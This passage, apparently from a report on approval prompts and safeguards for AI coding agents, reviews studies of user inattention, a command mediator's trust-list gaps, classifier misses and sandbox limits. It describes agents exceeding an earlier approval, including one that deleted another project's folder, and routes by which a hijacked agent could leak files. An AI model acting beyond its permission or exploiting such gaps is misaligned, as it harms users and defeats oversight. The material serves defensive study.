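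These results depend mainly on the trust list, a set of programs whose commands can pass without a prompt if the analysis finds nothing wrong. The prototype marked 83.4% of the ordinary commands uninspectable only because their programs were not on the list. Adding those programs would remove many prompts but also give an attacker more trusted programs to misuse. All 133 abuses that passed without a prompt used a program already on the list. With a shorter list, the prototype would catch more of these abuses but interrupt the user even more often. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only the commands can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

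Neither percentage applies directly to daily use. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 wrote to temporary folders and 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote to project files that would do harm only if a later step used them. Weng regards the remaining 21 as real gaps in the analysis, so 10.0% may overstate the serious misses. The 87.0% could also be too high for a typical developer, because tldr-pages covers 6,503 tools and the test weighted obscure ones the same as everyday ones.

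Better analysis can help somewhat. After Weng extended the program to detect more commands that write outside the project or read passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%.

### How often people refuse

An approval screen that shows the whole action helps only if someone reads it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reader would also approve most routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary language, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

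Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about possible damage than a developer would. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to have a classifier, rather than the user, review actions. Even if developers at work rejected such commands three times as often as these testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

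Developers describe themselves as more careful when researchers ask them directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

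Many developers who review code carefully still approve some of an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, which was not a significant difference. Developers were least careful about access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. These are the actions most likely to send data out.

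Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be just because heavy users hear about more problems and face more prompts.

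Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This supports showing the changes when an application asks for renewed approval, but the survey doesn't establish that diffs made developers more careful, since careful developers may be more likely to read them.

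Asking users to write rules in advance may not reduce the burden much either. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than approving each action separately or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions themselves, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

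### Complete but not understood

A person may read a complete dialog and still not know what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. One prompt showed the complete command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do, as with the Antigravity script.

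Weng's design is meant to guarantee that the dialog is accurate, but leaves the problem of whether users understand it for later research. Delimarsky also acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command even when the dialog shows it in full with a warning.

Anthropic's experiment can't show whether testers who approved the dangerous command failed to read it or read it without recognising the danger. Asking them afterwards what the command would have done could help to distinguish the two. People who have stopped reading need fewer prompts, but those who read without understanding need a plain explanation of what the action will do. For the picnic message, the application might add, "This sends a list from your notes to an address outside your contacts."

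A complete display is still useful, even though only about one tester in seven refused the dangerous command. If the dangerous part had been beyond the edge of the field, those testers would presumably have approved it too.

### Protection when review fails

Some protection has to work when nobody reads the dialog. A classifier can examine the whole tool call even when the screen shows only part of it, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. Classifiers are worse at detecting when an agent has exceeded the user's permission. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions through Claude Code's automatic mode, it stopped only 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The classifier allowed it because deleting a local file is usually routine.

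A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without anyone having to judge each action. The operating system restricts which files the agent's commands can reach and which network addresses they can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that both limits are necessary because without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any private files it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain access to the network. Sandboxing also reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers run outside it, so it would not have stopped the messages sent through the WhatsApp server. To cover those servers too, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even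 then, any setup that allows outgoing network connections can leak data the agent can read.
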